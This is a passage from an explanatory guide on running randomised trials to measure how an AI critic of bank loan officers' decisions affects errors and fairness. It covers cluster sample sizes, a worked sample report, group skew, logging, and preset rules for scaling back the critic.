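Randomising by file assumes that comments on one file don't affect decisions about another. Ben-Michael and colleagues stated this assumption and used only first arrests to make it more believable. The assumption will often be wrong when officers use a critic every day. Officers who have learned from its comments, or who take less care because they expect it to catch their errors, will carry those habits to files where its comments are hidden. Comparing hidden and shown files misses any change that affects both.

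Suppose teams that have never used the critic make 100 errors per 1,000 applications. In teams that use it, officers become less careful and make 115 errors per 1,000 applications when it is hidden and 85 when it is shown. Comparing applications within those teams suggests that the critic prevents 30 errors per 1,000, but the improvement over working without it is 15.

To measure such anticipatory effects, the bank has to assign whole teams to work with or without the critic, and should assign whole branches if officers in different teams share an office. It can still hide the critic on some files in the teams that use it. Comparing those files with files from teams without the critic shows how expectation and learning have changed the officers' work. The randomised trial in Kenyan clinics assigned the tool by clinician, a level between file and team, so clinicians could still have learned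 from colleagues at the same clinic.

Randomising by team requires far more files. Decisions within a team tend to resemble each other, because the members share a manager, habits and a local market, so each extra file from the same team adds less information. The usual way to allow for this is to multiply the number of files by:

1 + (m − 1)·ρ

Here m is the number of files per team and ρ is the correlation between outcomes in the same team. If the bank randomises by file, it needs about 2,400 files per group to detect a fall in errors from 10% to 7.7%, with the same significance level and power as in the tests for skew. If it randomises by team, and each team handles 200 files and ρ is only 0.02, the multiplier is about 5, so the bank needs about 12,000 files per group, or 60 teams with the critic and 60 without.

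Adding files per team soon stops helping. Even with unlimited files, the bank would need about 48 teams in each group. Few banks have that many lending teams, and someone also has to work out which decisions were wrong. A smaller bank could measure each team's errors before the trial and compare how much they change, which usually reduces the number of teams needed. With only ten teams, it will probably detect only large effects and should not treat an unclear result as evidence that the critic has no effect.

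### A report on 1,000 decisions

The tables below show a sample report for the running example of the bank. Officers recorded a first decision on each of 1,000 applications, saw the critic's comments, and then made a final decision. For simplicity, the example assumes that officers never change their minds without the critic.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Objections | 124 |
| Reversals | 77 |
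| Right reversals | 50 |
| Wrong reversals | 27 |
| Errors before and after comments | 100 → 77 |
| Errors weighted by severity | 192 → 123 |
| Share of the gap between human-alone and AI-alone decisions that the critic closes | 62% |

The net-effect formula uses the counts of right and wrong reversals. In the severity row, a severe error counts as 24 ordinary ones, as in the earlier example. The officers' first decisions included four severe errors. The critic removed three of those and added one, so the weighted total fell by 36%, from 4 × 24 + 96 = 192 to 2 × 24 + 75 = 123. The simple count fell by 23%. But the weighted result depends on very few cases, and two more severe errors among the wrong reversals would remove most of this fall.

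The next table shows the direction of the reversals for two groups of applicants.

| | Employees (700) | Self-employed (300) |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals that became refusals | 30 | 35 |
| Of these, wrong | 8 | 15 |
| Refusals that became approvals | 10 | 2 |
| Of these, wrong | 3 | 1 |
| Change in approval rate | −2.9 points | −11 points |

The critic reduces errors in both groups, but it causes a wrong refusal for 5% of self-employed applicants, compared with about 1% of employees. Self-employed applicants' files may contain more flaws, which would explain some of the 35 extra refusals, but 15 of those refusals were wrong. The bank should run the tests for skew before it relies on the critic for this group.

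The share of the gap closed is a measure made up for this example. The gap between the human-alone and AI-alone decisions is 124 files, because all 124 of the AI's objections would have taken effect if it had decided alone. The officers switched to the AI's decision in 77 of those files, which closed 62% of the gap. This equals the switch fraction because every reversal followed an objection. But the switch fraction requires the officers' first judgements, whereas the bank can estimate the share of the gap closed without them, by comparing how often the officers' decisions differ from the AI's in files where its criticism was hidden and in files where it was shown. In the Wisconsin court, disagreement with the tool fell from 30.1% to 24.5%, which closed about 19% of the gap.

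A higher share isn't necessarily better, since making every objection binding would close the gap but raise errors from 77 to 84. A share near 100% would also make it harder to argue under the EU AI Act that the critic has no material influence.

### What to log and when to reduce the critic's power

The bank can produce such a report only if it keeps the right records from the start. For each file, it should log:

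- the version of the critic, its instructions and whether random assignment hid or showed its comments
- every comment, including hidden ones, and whether the critic had no objection
- the officer's first and final decisions and the reason for any change
- whether the officer opened the comments and how long the review took
- the independent reviewer's verdict and, later, whether the borrower repaid

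Time matters because a critic can add work without improving decisions. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a randomised trial at Meta in which showing AI-written fixes to code reviewers increased the time they spent looking at changes by 5.5%. Reviewers felt responsible for checking the fixes as well as the original code. The slowdown disappeared when Meta showed the fixes to the people who wrote the code but collapsed them for reviewers.

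The bank should decide before the trial which results would make it reduce the critic's power. Otherwise, managers who have already paid for the critic may explain away a bad result.

| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| Wrong reversals do more harm than right ones prevent | Stop showing the critic on those kinds of file |
| Officers accept false objections about as often as true ones | Remove any block or penalty for overriding, and show only objections that cite a document |
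| Wrong refusals are concentrated in one group | Suspend objections to that group's approvals until the bank finds the cause |
| Officers miss more faults when they can see that the critic has no objection | Stop displaying that result, and show objections only after a first decision |
| The critic closes nearly all of the gap | Treat it as a decision maker, and have a second officer review a sample of accepted objections |
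| Teams with the critic do worse on hidden files than teams without it | Use it on fewer files and have officers regularly work without it |

Limiting the critic to certain files may leave little benefit. Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated the best rule for when to show the Wisconsin tool and found that it should appear only for people with several high risk scores. Following that rule would reduce the judge's error rate by only about one percentage point compared with never showing the tool.

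Even if the trial goes well, the bank should still hide the critic on a random share of files, perhaps 5%, because a vendor's update or officers' growing trust can change the critic's effect. At 10,000 applications a year, that would be 500 files, enough to detect a large change within a year but not a small one.
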